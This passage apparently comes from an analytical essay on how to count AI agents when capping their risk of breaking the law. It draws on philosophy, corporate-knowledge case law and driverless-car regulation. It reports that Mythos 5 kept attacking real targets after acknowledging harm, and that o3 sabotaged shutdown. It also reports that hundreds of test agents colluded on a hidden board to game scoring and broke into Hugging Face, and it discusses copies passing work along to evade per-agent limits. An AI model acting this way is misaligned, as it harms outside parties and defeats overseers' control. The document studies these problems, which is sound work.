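AISI later examined what Mythos 5 does when it learns of a risk partway through a task. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its work, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then go ahead. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a separate analysis by Anthropic, in which the model began the attack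 in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

Checking each action or reassessing a plan midway helps only if the agent acts on what it learns, and under these conditions Mythos 5 often did not. Judging the plan at the start would probably not have helped either, since Kumari reports that the model turned to the real project only after its first attempts at the assigned challenge had failed.

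## Counting per instance, and when copies are one agent

When risk is limited per task, the count restarts at zero with every assignment. If the calling agent is allowed up to 0.01 expected violations on each account, a copy that works through ten accounts is allowed up to 0.1. Adding up the risk from everything one instance does would close this gap. An instance can record the risk it has used and stop at the limit without consulting any other copy.

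There is also a philosophical reason to count this way. A rule against breaking the law limits what somebody does, so the acts to add together seem to be those of one agent. It is nearly always obvious which acts belong to one person, but often unclear which belong to one AI agent, because anyone can copy software in seconds.

### Limits on one's own conduct

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described two ways a moral theory can take rights seriously. One is to aim for as few rights violations as possible. An official should then punish a man he knows to be innocent if that would calm a mob about to kill several others. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do to others. In that case, the official may not punish the innocent man, even to save the others.

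Samuel Scheffler called such rules agent-centred restrictions in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Many philosophers now call them agent-relative constraints, because each agent answers for its own conduct. Each agent must not break the rule, but doesn't have to minimise how often people in general break it. Scheffler doubted that anyone could justify them. If violations are so bad, it seems odd to forbid one that would prevent five others of the same kind.

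O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following in this form, whatever its standing in morality. Suppose the calling agent learns that a rival agency's agent will ring a debtor five times at midnight. It could prevent those five illegal calls by making one illegal call itself, at 9:30 p.m., to tell her to switch off her phone. An agent built to minimise violations would make that call, but a law-following agent would refuse to break the law itself and would leave the rival to the regulator.

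If a limit on risk works the same way, other agents' violations do not count against an agent's allowance. Suppose each agent is allowed 0.01 expected violations, and two copies have each used 0.006. If they are two agents, both may continue, but if they are one agent, it has used 0.012 and should already have stopped.

This reasoning has a gap, because an agent-relative constraint leaves out what others do but need not add up everything that one agent does. The absolutists Tarsney describes treat one person's choices as separately as they treat the choices of different people, so on their view it would not matter whether the two copies are one agent. We can use a theory of identity to decide whose risks it makes sense to add, but the reason for adding them at all is still that the total can become so large.

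### Candidates for the agent

Writers on AI systems have proposed at least six definitions of the agent. Suppose again that the agency runs 20 copies of one model, and that a thousand agencies use the same model.

| Candidate | Two acts belong to one agent if they come from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | One continuing exchange and its record | A call log that one copy starts and another continues makes them one agent |
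| Instance | One running copy | The agency has 20 agents |
| Weights | The same trained parameters | All copies at all thousand agencies are one agent |
| Character | The same personality | A polite caller and a stern caller are two agents, even on the same model |
| Swarm | Copies that work together, perhaps of different models | The agency's 20 copies may be one agent |
| Model family | Successive versions of one line of models | The agent survives every update |

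In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He considers this entity a "quasi-agent", with states that work somewhat like beliefs and desires.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the reasons for each step. The thing a user talks to changes during a conversation, but the model's weights don't. The same weights also behave so differently in different contexts that no single description fits them. Hardware doesn't fit either, since one reply can need several processors and the next message may go to another server. A virtual instance avoids this problem because it can move between machines, just as an online shopping basket stays the same whichever computer stores it. But some services switch models mid-conversation, and the user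 would then be talking to two minds in turn. Chalmers's solution is the thread, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the one before.

A conversation thread may connect the models that take part in it less closely than it seems to. *Where is the Mind?* points out that a model passes much richer information forward internally, from one word to the next, than a transcript can hold. A new model that takes over the conversation gets only the transcript.

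Chalmers is not writing about limits on risk. Applying his view to them has the advantage that the record of past risk stays with the conversation, so a copy that takes over a file also takes over the 0.006 already used. The drawback is that threads are easy to start, so an agency that opened a new conversation every morning would have a new agent with a full allowance each time.

Another view is that the agent is the character, because thinking of the character as having beliefs and aims is the best way to predict what it will write next. Chalmers considers this view but does not favour it. The character would be a poor unit for a limit on risk, since the agency could get a new allowance by giving the caller a different name and manner.

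### One tree or 47,000

Some writers compare AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, which suggests that there are many trees, but the shared roots suggest that there is one. A cutting planted elsewhere would have the same genes but no connection to the grove, while a branch grafted onto a trunk from a different aspen would be connected to the grove despite having different genes.

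The right count depends on why one is counting. This problem seldom arises with people, because counting them by body, memories or motives gives the same number. Anyone who assumes the same of AI systems can make two opposite mistakes. They may expect one copy to be more consistent than it is, or they may expect separate copies to act independently. Copies that have never exchanged a message might still coordinate, because each can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do itself.

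*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* makes the comparison more exact by considering two actions at a time. The actions might come from the same weights, or at least from models with the same original training. They might share a context, internal activations or a memory bank. Training might have rewarded them together, or put them in the same type of role. Two actions can be the same in some of these ways but not others. For example, a developer could have Claude and GPT take turns writing one text and train them as a single player, so that they share a context and a reward but no weights.

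Several of these senses matter for a limit on risk. Copies with the same weights are likely to misread a statute in the same way. Copies that share a memory can notice that they are about to make an eighth call to the same debtor. Copies rewarded together in training have an incentive to help one another get past a limit. These concerns group the same calls in three different ways, and the limit can't use all three groupings as its unit.

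The limit exists to keep the total number of violations low. If the count depends on its purpose, that is a reason against using any unit that a deployer can multiply at will, such as conversations, characters or instances. The weights and the model family are much harder to multiply, but counting by either would treat a thousand unrelated agencies as one agent.

### Agents with the same goals

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, gives the most developed account of AI identity in law. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which somebody lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to their door, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether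 the other companies' agents belong with them.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which traces an act to a human who is responsible for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. They want thick identification because they think the law will have to deter AI agents directly, and a penalty deters an agent only if it gets in the way of that agent's goals.

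They explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But suppose both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, and neither minds which. Anna will then willingly confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her money before a court can take it. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. The number of agents therefore depends on what the twins want, even though there are two bodies in both cases.

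The example also applies to risk, although Arbel and colleagues do not discuss a risk limit. Suppose each twin has an allowance of 0.01. If the twins have separate goals, Anna loses something when she reaches her limit and has to stop. But if they are content for either one to succeed, she hands the work to Betty. The twenty copies at the collection agency resemble the second pair, because the agency's goal is served equally well whichever copy collects the money.

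Twenty human debt collectors also work towards their employer's goal, but nobody thinks they are one person. Each of them also wants her own wages and fears her own conviction. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. An AI system might want the user to get help, or it might want to give that help itself, and only in the second case would its copies have different goals.

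A law-following agent could have goals of both types at once. It may want the agency's debts collected by any copy, while its constraint is only that it must not break the law itself. Each copy can then obey its own constraint and pass the rest of the work to another copy, so that together they achieve the shared goal at a higher total risk than any single copy could have taken. Managers do something similar when they make sure that a subordinate makes a doubtful decision. So if agents share their goals but not their constraints, a limit on each agent will do little to limit the total risk.

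Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research that offer some evidence of how models treat their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held the only copy of them, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about the survival of their copies. Their inference is cautious, but the instruction also said that the model would never run again, which could have changed its behaviour for other reasons.

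### Swarms, updates and hidden goals

Arbel and colleagues list difficulties with their own approach, and most of them would also affect a limit on risk.

In a swarm, it is hard to tell where one coherent set of goals ends and another begins. The copy that tests the network speed and the copy that picks a router setting have different immediate aims but the same final one. Depending on how broadly one describes a goal, nearly all the agents at the agency share it or nearly none do. The authors also ask how to count agents from different companies that work together. If shared goals defined the unit, these agents would count as one, and two developers would be using up the same allowance.

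An agent's parts can also be replaced over time, like the planks of the ship of Theseus. Suppose the calling agent has used 0.009 of its 0.01 risk allowance when the developer updates its weights. If the agent is the weights, the new version starts at zero, and a developer who updates weekly renews the allowance every week. If the agent is the conversation or the model family, the 0.009 still counts. An update that corrects a misreading of the law gives good reason to expect less risk from later calls, but it does not undo the calls already made.

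An instance may exist for only a few seconds. A limit per instance is a limit per action if the agency starts a new instance for each call, or a limit per task if it starts one for each account. How long an instance lasts is a technical choice that usually has nothing to do with the law. Even a long-lived instance may lose the early part of its record if the software shortens its context to save space.

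Finally, nobody can see a model's goals directly. Arbel and colleagues are content to infer them from behaviour, and they don't require an agent to be conscious or to have real desires. But they admit that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. A court can look back over months of behaviour. A copy that has to decide whether another copy's risk counts against its own needs the answer before it makes the call. (Their remedy is a new type of company, owned by people and run by AIs, which gives the law a single party to deal with.)

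### Which identity models accept

One could ask the models, as researchers did in two experiments. The models came from six developers, and none was newer than early 2026. In both experiments, the researchers gave a model an identity in its system prompt, the standing instruction it receives before a conversation. They then told the model that they might switch its identity and asked it to rate the alternatives.

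The first experiment tested 15 models with seven identities, running each combination ten times. One identity described the model as its weights and another as a character. The other five were comparisons, including a reworded version of the weights text, a version that contradicted itself, a list of rules and a plain professional role. On a scale from −2 to +2, the weights scored 0.59, and the character and the reworded text each scored 0.58. The professional role scored about zero, the list of rules −0.96 and the self-contradictory text −1.72. The models evidently responded to what the texts meant, since rewording barely changed the score while contradictions lowered it sharply.

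The second experiment gave 13 models a choice of six identities: the single instance, the weights, all instances running at the same time, the model family, the character, and the model together with its memory and tools. When the system prompt contained only a name and the words "an AI assistant", 11 of the 13 models rated the character highest, at 4.1 out of 5 on average. Their ratings of the other identities varied. Grok 4.1 rated the single instance only 1.18, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the model family 4.4 and the weights 2.6.

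But models mostly kept whichever identity they already had, choosing it as their favourite in 75 to 96% of trials, depending on the identity. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which never chose to remain the collective of all running instances. The identity a model started with explained between 15 and 55% of the variation in its ratings, about as much as the appeal of the identity on offer.

This is a good reason not to base the unit on a model's self-description. If a paragraph in the system prompt can make a model regard itself as a single instance, the deployer who writes that paragraph can choose how much risk the agent may run. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so the ratings partly reflect the developers' policies. The ratings also record only what a model says, which may differ from what it does. A commenter on *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the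 same"* suggested looking at "revealed identity", which includes whether an AI system cooperates with another as it would with itself. A model could describe itself as one instance among many and still hand over its work to a copy as soon as it reached its limit.

More basically, a limit on an agent's risk of breaking the law doesn't depend on how the agent thinks of itself. Similarly, last year's points stay on a driver's licence even if she sincerely feels like a new person every January.

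A model's self-description does matter for how designers word the rule. If an instruction says that "you" may incur up to 0.01 expected violations, "you" could mean a single instance or the character found in every copy, depending on how the model describes itself. Designers would avoid this ambiguity by specifying which acts to count.

### One instance becomes seventeen

Suppose each instance has a limit of 0.01 expected violations, and each call it makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being illegal. An instance stops after 60 calls, having used 0.006 of the 0.01, and 17 copies replace it, each with its full memory. How many more calls the copies may make depends on how the limit applies to them.

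| Rule | Allowance per copy | Calls per copy | Highest total, including the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy starts afresh | 0.01 | 100 | 0.006 + 17 × 0.01 = 0.176 |
| Each copy inherits the history | 0.004 | 40 | 0.006 + 17 × 0.004 = 0.074 |
| The copies divide what is left | 0.004 ÷ 17, or about 0.00024 | 2 | 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.01 |

Starting afresh makes sense if every copy is a new agent, and dividing the remainder makes sense if all the copies are one agent. The middle rule fits an idea from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a person who divides into two, each with all of the original's memories and intentions. They cannot both be the original, because then they would be the same person. But each is connected to the original's past as people normally are to their own, and Parfit thought this connection is what matters. On that view, every copy should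 regard the first 60 calls as part of its own past, but it has no such connection to the calls the other 16 are making now.

If copies inherit the history, each copy's own record would stay within 0.01, but the total could be more than seven times that limit. The total also depends on when the instance copies itself. It could reach 0.17 if the instance does so before its first call, but only 0.026 if it waits until it has used 0.009.

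Repeated copying raises the total further. Suppose each of the 17 copies uses half of its remaining 0.004 and is then replaced by 17 more, which each use half of what they inherit, and so on. The first generation adds 0.034 expected violations, the second 0.289 and the third about 2.5. By then the total is about 2.8, although no copy has a record above 0.0095. A rule that gives each copy the full remaining allowance therefore sets no upper bound on the total.

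These figures are upper limits, and the actual total depends on how much work there is. If only 100 calls remain, making them all adds 0.01, however many copies share the work. The copies could make all 100 if each started afresh or inherited the history, but at most 40 if they divided the remaining risk allowance.

Dividing the risk equally allows each copy two calls, or 34 in all, and leaves six of the 40 calls unused. With more than 40 copies, each share would be smaller than the risk of one call, so no copy could make a call. A shared counter would avoid this, and so would giving larger shares to the copies that make calls than to those that only read files. Both require the copies to communicate, or somebody to plan the division in advance.

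Copies can also merge, for example when one instance takes over the notes of several others. Suppose two copies have each inherited 0.006 from the same original and used another 0.002. Adding up their records gives 0.016, but that counts the original's calls twice. The correct total is 0.01, so the merged instance is exactly at the limit. The records have to list individual calls as well as totals so that shared calls are counted only once.

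The rule of dividing doesn't depend on whether the copies are the same agent, just as a will can split an estate among seventeen heirs without implying that they are one person. But the rule does require the copies to have a common ancestor. If the agency starts 17 separate instances on Monday morning instead of copying one that is already running, there is no earlier allowance to divide, and the total risk can again reach 0.17.

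### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

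OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks they could not complete in the required way. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to get a passing score without doing the task. About 700 of them later joined the attack to try to find out how the scoring worked.

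How many agents attacked Hugging Face? The candidates give very different answers, and so would a limit of 0.01 expected violations per agent.

| What counts as the agent | Agents in the attack | Total allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Instance or conversation | About 700 | 7 |
| Weights | 2 | 0.02 |
| Swarm with a shared goal | 1 | 0.01 |

Counting by weights gives two attackers, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is strange because the public also uses GPT-5.6 Sol. On this view, one of the two attackers was also helping people with unrelated tasks such as homework during the attack, and most copies of it never saw the message board.

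A good deal of evidence supports counting the group as one. The agents had a common objective, and one of them sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the result, as the twins do when they don't mind which of them succeeds.

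Other details fit better with there being many agents. The agents that ran the experiments often needed persuading. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, pressured them, and in one message argued that the recipient had no score left to lose. That argument would be pointless if the recipient cared only about the group. The agents thought of one another as peers, sometimes came into conflict, and made up rules for who could use or veto what. At least one decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have helped out of a habit of taking requests rather than because they shared a single set of goals.

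Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

Human law can deal with such groups without treating them as one person. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a member of a conspiracy can be guilty of crimes that other members commit to further it. An agent could follow a similar rule and include in its own risk any illegal act by others that it knowingly helps to bring about. But if 700 agents each counted the same attack, adding up their figures would overstate the number of violations, as with the eight copies that call one debtor.

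The choice of unit hardly mattered for the agents that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that these agents recognised it as out of scope and unethical, so an honest estimate of the risk of breaking the law would have been far above any sensible threshold for a single action. The unit matters more for an agent that contributed something small and innocent-looking, such as an answer to a technical question. Its act might carry a risk of 0.001, which a limit per instance would allow but a limit on the whole group might forbid.

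The group also took shape gradually. On the evening of 8 July the agents were working alone. Within hours over 50 of them were on the board, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 were attacking the same target. If shared goals define the agent, then hundreds of agents became one over three days. Suppose each had accumulated a risk of 0.001 before joining, a tenth of the limit. The merged agent would start with a total of 0.7, seventy times the limit, before it did anything. If some members then left, somebody would have to decide how much of the 0.7 to assign to each of them.

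## Counting per deployment or across a developer's fleet

Depending on the theory of identity used, Hugging Face had between one and about 700 attackers. Counting by deployment avoids that dispute. OpenAI launched all of those agents and could stop them, so this method adds their risk into one total, regardless of their goals. Counting by fleet also includes the risk from what all other copies of the developer's models do for every customer.

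### What the deployer can see and stop

The collection agency writes the instructions that all its copies follow, keeps their logs, and can switch them all off in one afternoon. It also receives the complaints about late calls, and its staff can trace those calls to the copies' reliance on area codes and correct every copy by changing one line of the instructions. The deployment is probably the smallest unit in which one party can both find a shared mistake and fix it in every copy.

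A total for the whole deployment is also harder to evade than a total for a smaller unit, because splitting an action or copying an instance doesn't change it unless the copies do more work.

The boundary is still not fixed, because a deployment is defined by its purpose and configuration, and the agency chooses both. It could call its northern and southern campaigns two deployments and claim an allowance for each. Some cases are unclear even when nobody is trying to evade a limit. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who hands market research, a product prototype and an investor pitch to three AI agents, with no human oversight. That could be three deployments, or one deployment whose purpose is to start a company. Counting everything an organisation's agents do would remove this ambiguity, but a hospital's billing and drug orders would then count toward the same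 total.

A worse problem is that most deployers make too few calls to measure their own risk. If an agency makes 10,000 calls a month with a 1 in 10,000 risk on each, it has a 37% chance of a month with no illegal calls, so a month without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. As a rule of thumb, *n* lawful calls in a row give 95% confidence that the risk per call is below about 3/*n*, provided that errors are independent and somebody has checked the calls correctly. To stay within 0.01 expected violations a month, the agency needs a risk per call of no more than one in a million. Showing that at the same confidence would take about 3 million lawful calls in a row, which the agency would need 25 years to make.

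A developer whose customers make 10 million such calls a month would have enough in nine days, if the customers shared their results. But the developer could not show that quickly that its whole fleet stays within 0.01. That always takes a record 300 times as large as the monthly volume, so the developer would also need 25 years.

### What an organisation knows

A deployment may also have information that no single copy has. Suppose one copy reads letters in which debtors withdraw their consent to artificial-voice calls, and other copies make the calls without seeing the letters. Of the month's 10,000 calls, 50 will go to people who have written such a letter. A calling copy that knows only this proportion puts the risk of each call at 0.5%. Someone who compared the letters with the call list would put the risk close to 100% for those 50 calls and close to zero for the rest.

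The expected number of violations is 50 in both cases. But a 1% threshold on each call allows all 10,000 calls in the first case and stops the 50 illegal ones in the second. So the designer has to decide both which acts to add together and whose evidence determines the risk of each act.

American courts have faced a similar question about companies. Some have answered it with the collective knowledge doctrine, which treats a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by giving a single teller two to four cheques for smaller sums. The bank was legally required to report each withdrawal but reported none until a grand jury demanded its records.

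Failing to report was a crime only if the bank did it wilfully, which required knowledge of the duty. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the staff knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted the customer and two head tellers. On appeal, Judge Bownes approved the instruction. He reasoned that large companies divide their work into small parts, so a company should not be able to plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had put the parts together.

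Kolt and colleagues suggest that designers could have an agent follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human. A human in the place of a copy that makes calls would be an employee who had never seen the letters, and she might well be innocent. If each copy meets only that standard, every copy can behave acceptably while the agency commits 50 violations it could have prevented by checking its own files.

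The case supports less than people sometimes claim. The trial judge let the jury add up employees' knowledge but not their intentions. To find that the bank acted wilfully, jurors had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference", which they were to judge partly by how well it had informed its staff and checked their compliance. The prosecution also may not have needed to add up employees' knowledge, because there was plenty of evidence that individuals knew the rule. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not reported McDonough because he was "a good customer".

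The bank's lawyers objected that the instruction would let jurors convict a company for negligently running a poor communications network. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the precedents cited for the doctrine do not support it. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to use collective knowledge to prove fraud against the government under the False Claims Act. The court thought the doctrine would punish companies for a loose kind of knowledge that the statute does not cover.

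These are objections to blaming a company for something that nobody in it understood. They have less force here because a risk limit doesn't assign blame, and because copies of an agent can search a shared file far more easily than tellers can compare notes. But pooling has limits. A law firm may have to keep one client's papers away from the team acting for another. Pooling across a fleet would mean a developer reading the files of a thousand competing agencies, many of which have promised their customers to keep those files private.

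In the bank's case, a total also determined how serious each act was. Every failure to report was a felony because, together, the failures formed a pattern involving more than $100,000 within twelve months. The bank argued that the whole pattern was one felony. Bownes rejected this, citing another court's warning that an offender who had already passed $100,000 would face only minor penalties for the rest of the year. A cap on a deployment has the same problem if the only penalty is for exceeding it, since an agency that has used 0.02 faces no further penalty for going on to 10.

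### Choosing what every copy will do

The developer chooses the model's dispositions through training, such as whether it tends to look up a debtor's address before ringing, and every copy then shares them. It doesn't decide whether a particular copy should ring a particular debtor at 8.40 p.m. Releasing the model is a single act with millions of foreseeable consequences, so it would be odd to judge it by the consequences of one telephone call.

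Even someone who prefers a limit per action seems to be led to this view, because releasing the agent is itself an action. If the release is expected to result in 1,000 illegal calls, with independent errors, it is almost certain to lead to a violation and so exceeds practically any threshold below certainty. Judging the developer's release therefore counts the total risk, which is missed when each copy considers only its next call.

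Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks the model itself to reason in a somewhat similar way. Because many people send similar messages, Claude is to treat its response as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send that message. It should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse them. The constitution also notes that copies share weights, so consistent mistakes compound. It is mostly about harm, not counting violations of law, but it shows that one copy can consider a whole population of cases without communicating with other copies.

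The argument does not by itself justify a fixed cap on the fleet. If the benefit of one call outweighs its expected harm, the benefit of ten million similar calls outweighs their expected harm by the same proportion. Judging the disposition by its total results therefore gives the same answer as judging one typical call, unless some benefit or harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of calls.

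The cost of making the model safer does not grow in proportion to the number of deployments. Suppose a legal review costs $100,000 and would halve the number of illegal calls, each of which does $500 worth of harm. An agency that expects one illegal call a month would prevent only $250 of harm a month by paying for the review, so it has little reason to. A developer whose fleet makes 1,000 such calls a month would prevent $250,000. The review is therefore worth buying once for the whole fleet, even though no single agency would find it worthwhile. This is a strong reason to judge the developer's precautions by their results across the fleet. The harm from a shared error may also grow faster than the number of illegal calls, if ten million in one month would do more than ten million times the damage of one.

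A model that misreads a statute does so because of its training, and the agency may have no way to notice. This weakens the objection that violations shouldn't be counted across a developer's fleet because deployers make choices after the release. Few people would attribute all of its customers' speeding to a car manufacturer, even though it knows some of them will speed, but a human driver decides to speed. The objection is stronger where the deployer's own instructions caused the violation. It is stronger still for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, because the developer chose the model's disposition but cannot see the logs, count the copies or withdraw a faulty version.

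### Knowing that some harm will happen

A construction company starts building a skyscraper, confident that on a project this large some workers will be hurt, however careful it is. A motorist drives through a crossing, aware that he is likely to hit the pedestrian in front of him. The company may be at least as sure as the motorist that somebody will be injured, yet the law usually treats the motorist much more harshly. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls the motorist's knowledge individualised and the company's statistical, and offers a qualified defence of treating the two kinds differently.

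American tort law draws a similar line. Someone who is substantially certain that an act will cause harm normally counts as intending the harm. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, advises courts to apply this rule only when the person knows that the harm will befall a particular victim or someone in a small, localised group. Without that limit, every large manufacturer would count as intending the injuries it knows its products will cause some customers.

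By analogy, a developer who knows that about 1,000 of its fleet's 10 million calls will be illegal is in a different position from a manager who orders one call knowing it is illegal. Whether the analogy works depends on the reasons for the distinction.

Simons appeals partly to how concentrated a risk is. Exposing one person to a high risk of serious harm is ordinarily much harder to justify than spreading the same expected harm thinly over many people. This reasoning applies poorly to illegality, because many offences have no particular victim. Even when there is a victim, such as a debtor called at 9.40 p.m., the call is equally illegal whether the caller knew that she had moved or only knew that one debtor in 10,000 had.

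He also argues that if a company can justify exposing one worker to a small risk, with proper precautions and for a worthwhile purpose, then exposing many more workers to the same risk does not make it a knowing wrongdoer. A small firm may be more culpable because it doesn't provide helmets, even though fewer people get hurt there.

This second reason applies only partly to the agency. The building company can argue that its work is lawful and worth doing despite the injuries. The agency cannot defend an illegal call by its benefits, because the legislature has already forbidden such calls. At most, it can argue that placing the call was reasonable given the evidence it had.

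Sometimes the law accepts that excuse. Under the US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a collector can escape liability for an unintentional violation caused by an honest error if it maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. But the Supreme Court held in *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010) that this defence does not cover a collector's mistaken reading of the Act itself. An agency that checks addresses properly may be excused when a debtor has just moved, but not when all copies of its AI agent misunderstand which calls the Act forbids.

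The scale argument is therefore most convincing for scattered mistakes of fact that remain after good precautions. It gives little support to a developer whose whole fleet relies on one misreading of a statute. Simons is also writing about justification and blame, and a total can matter even when nobody is to blame. The construction company that nobody would charge with assault still has to count its injuries, insure against them and try to reduce them.

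### Driverless cars

Traffic law offers a precedent, because one company's software may drive thousands of cars, and those cars sometimes break the law. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless cars passing buses that had stopped with lights flashing to let children on or off. By 20 November the school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. By January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation, the count in Austin had passed 20, and the district said violations had continued after the recall.

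The district counted violations by incident and attributed them all to Waymo. The recall counted vehicles, but it corrected the software, through an update that every car received. No mechanic had to inspect the cars that the cameras had caught. The real unit of the defect was the software version, since any of the other cars would presumably have done the same.

An official of the district's police made a comparison that depends entirely on the choice of unit. About 98% of the people who receive one ticket for passing a school bus never receive a second, he said, which suggests that they learn, while Waymo's system kept repeating the violation. If each car is a driver, most of Waymo's cars may have as good a record as those people. If the software is the driver, it reoffended about twenty times in five months. (A fairer comparison would allow for how much more that one driver drives.)

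California had trouble recording such violations. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not write a ticket because there was no human driver to give it to. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. Each notice records one alleged violation by one vehicle, but the notices accumulate by company. The department can act on a pattern of notices because it issues the permits the company needs to operate in the state.

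The department had already suspended another company's driverless permits in October 2023. That company was Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, and one of its cars in San Francisco had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The suspension applied to all of Cruise's driverless cars in California, although only one had been in the crash. This treats the deployment as the unit, because the permits covered what one company ran in one state.

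Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to a rule for law-following agents, because it limits the risk of illegality. The government may authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally", and a vehicle travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act does not give a figure for that risk or specify whether it applies to a mile, a journey or a year. A car whose risk is acceptably low for one journey could therefore exceed the same limit over a year.

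Under the Act, each vehicle passes or fails the legality test, and the vehicle commits any infraction. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives, and a licensed operator oversees the journey when no one on board is responsible. Regulators can fine these companies, order them to put things right, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Risk is therefore assessed per vehicle, but the consequences fall on organisations and can affect every car of the same type.

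The Act sets two standards for safety, as distinct from legality, and they use different units. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which a regulator could assess vehicle by vehicle. The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without such vehicles, which is a total across every company's cars.

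### Large developers and small ones

A cap on each developer's fleet gives people less protection when the same work is split among more developers. Suppose the world needs 10 million debt-collection calls a month, and each developer's fleet is capped at 0.01 expected violations. If one developer's model makes all the calls, the total is at most 0.01 expected violations. If 100 developers' models make 100,000 calls each, the total can reach 1, and each call can be a hundred times riskier.

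The cap could even increase the number of violations. Suppose a large developer's model has a risk of one in 100 million per call, and small developers' models have a risk of one in 10 million. At first, the large developer makes all 10 million calls. Then a cap of 0.01 forces it to give up nine-tenths of them, and 90 small developers take over 100,000 calls each. The expected number of violations rises from 0.1 to 0.91.

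| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Calls by the large developer | 10 million | 1 million |
| Its expected violations | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Calls by small developers | 0 | 9 million |
| Their expected violations | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total expected violations | 0.1 | 0.91 |

Every developer now complies, but the expected number of violations is nine times as high because the calls have moved to models that are more likely to break the law. A large developer might keep the work by setting up subsidiaries or licensing its model to other firms, which would make the cap pointless.

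The natural reply is to limit the rate of violations, such as the number per million calls, so that large and small developers have to meet the same standard. In this example, limiting the rate would keep the calls with the more careful developer. A developer can also estimate a rate from a sample of calls, without knowing how many calls its customers will make next year.

But a rate depends on its denominator. Suppose, using invented figures, that driverless cars in a city drive 2 million miles in a school term, come up to a stopped school bus 500 times, and pass it illegally 20 times. Their record sounds excellent at one violation per 100,000 miles but terrible at one per 25 stopped buses. A deployer can also improve the rate by adding harmless actions. If the collection agency's agent makes 10,000 calls with one expected violation and then sends 90,000 legal text messages, its rate per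 action falls to a tenth of what it was, though it makes calls the same way as before.

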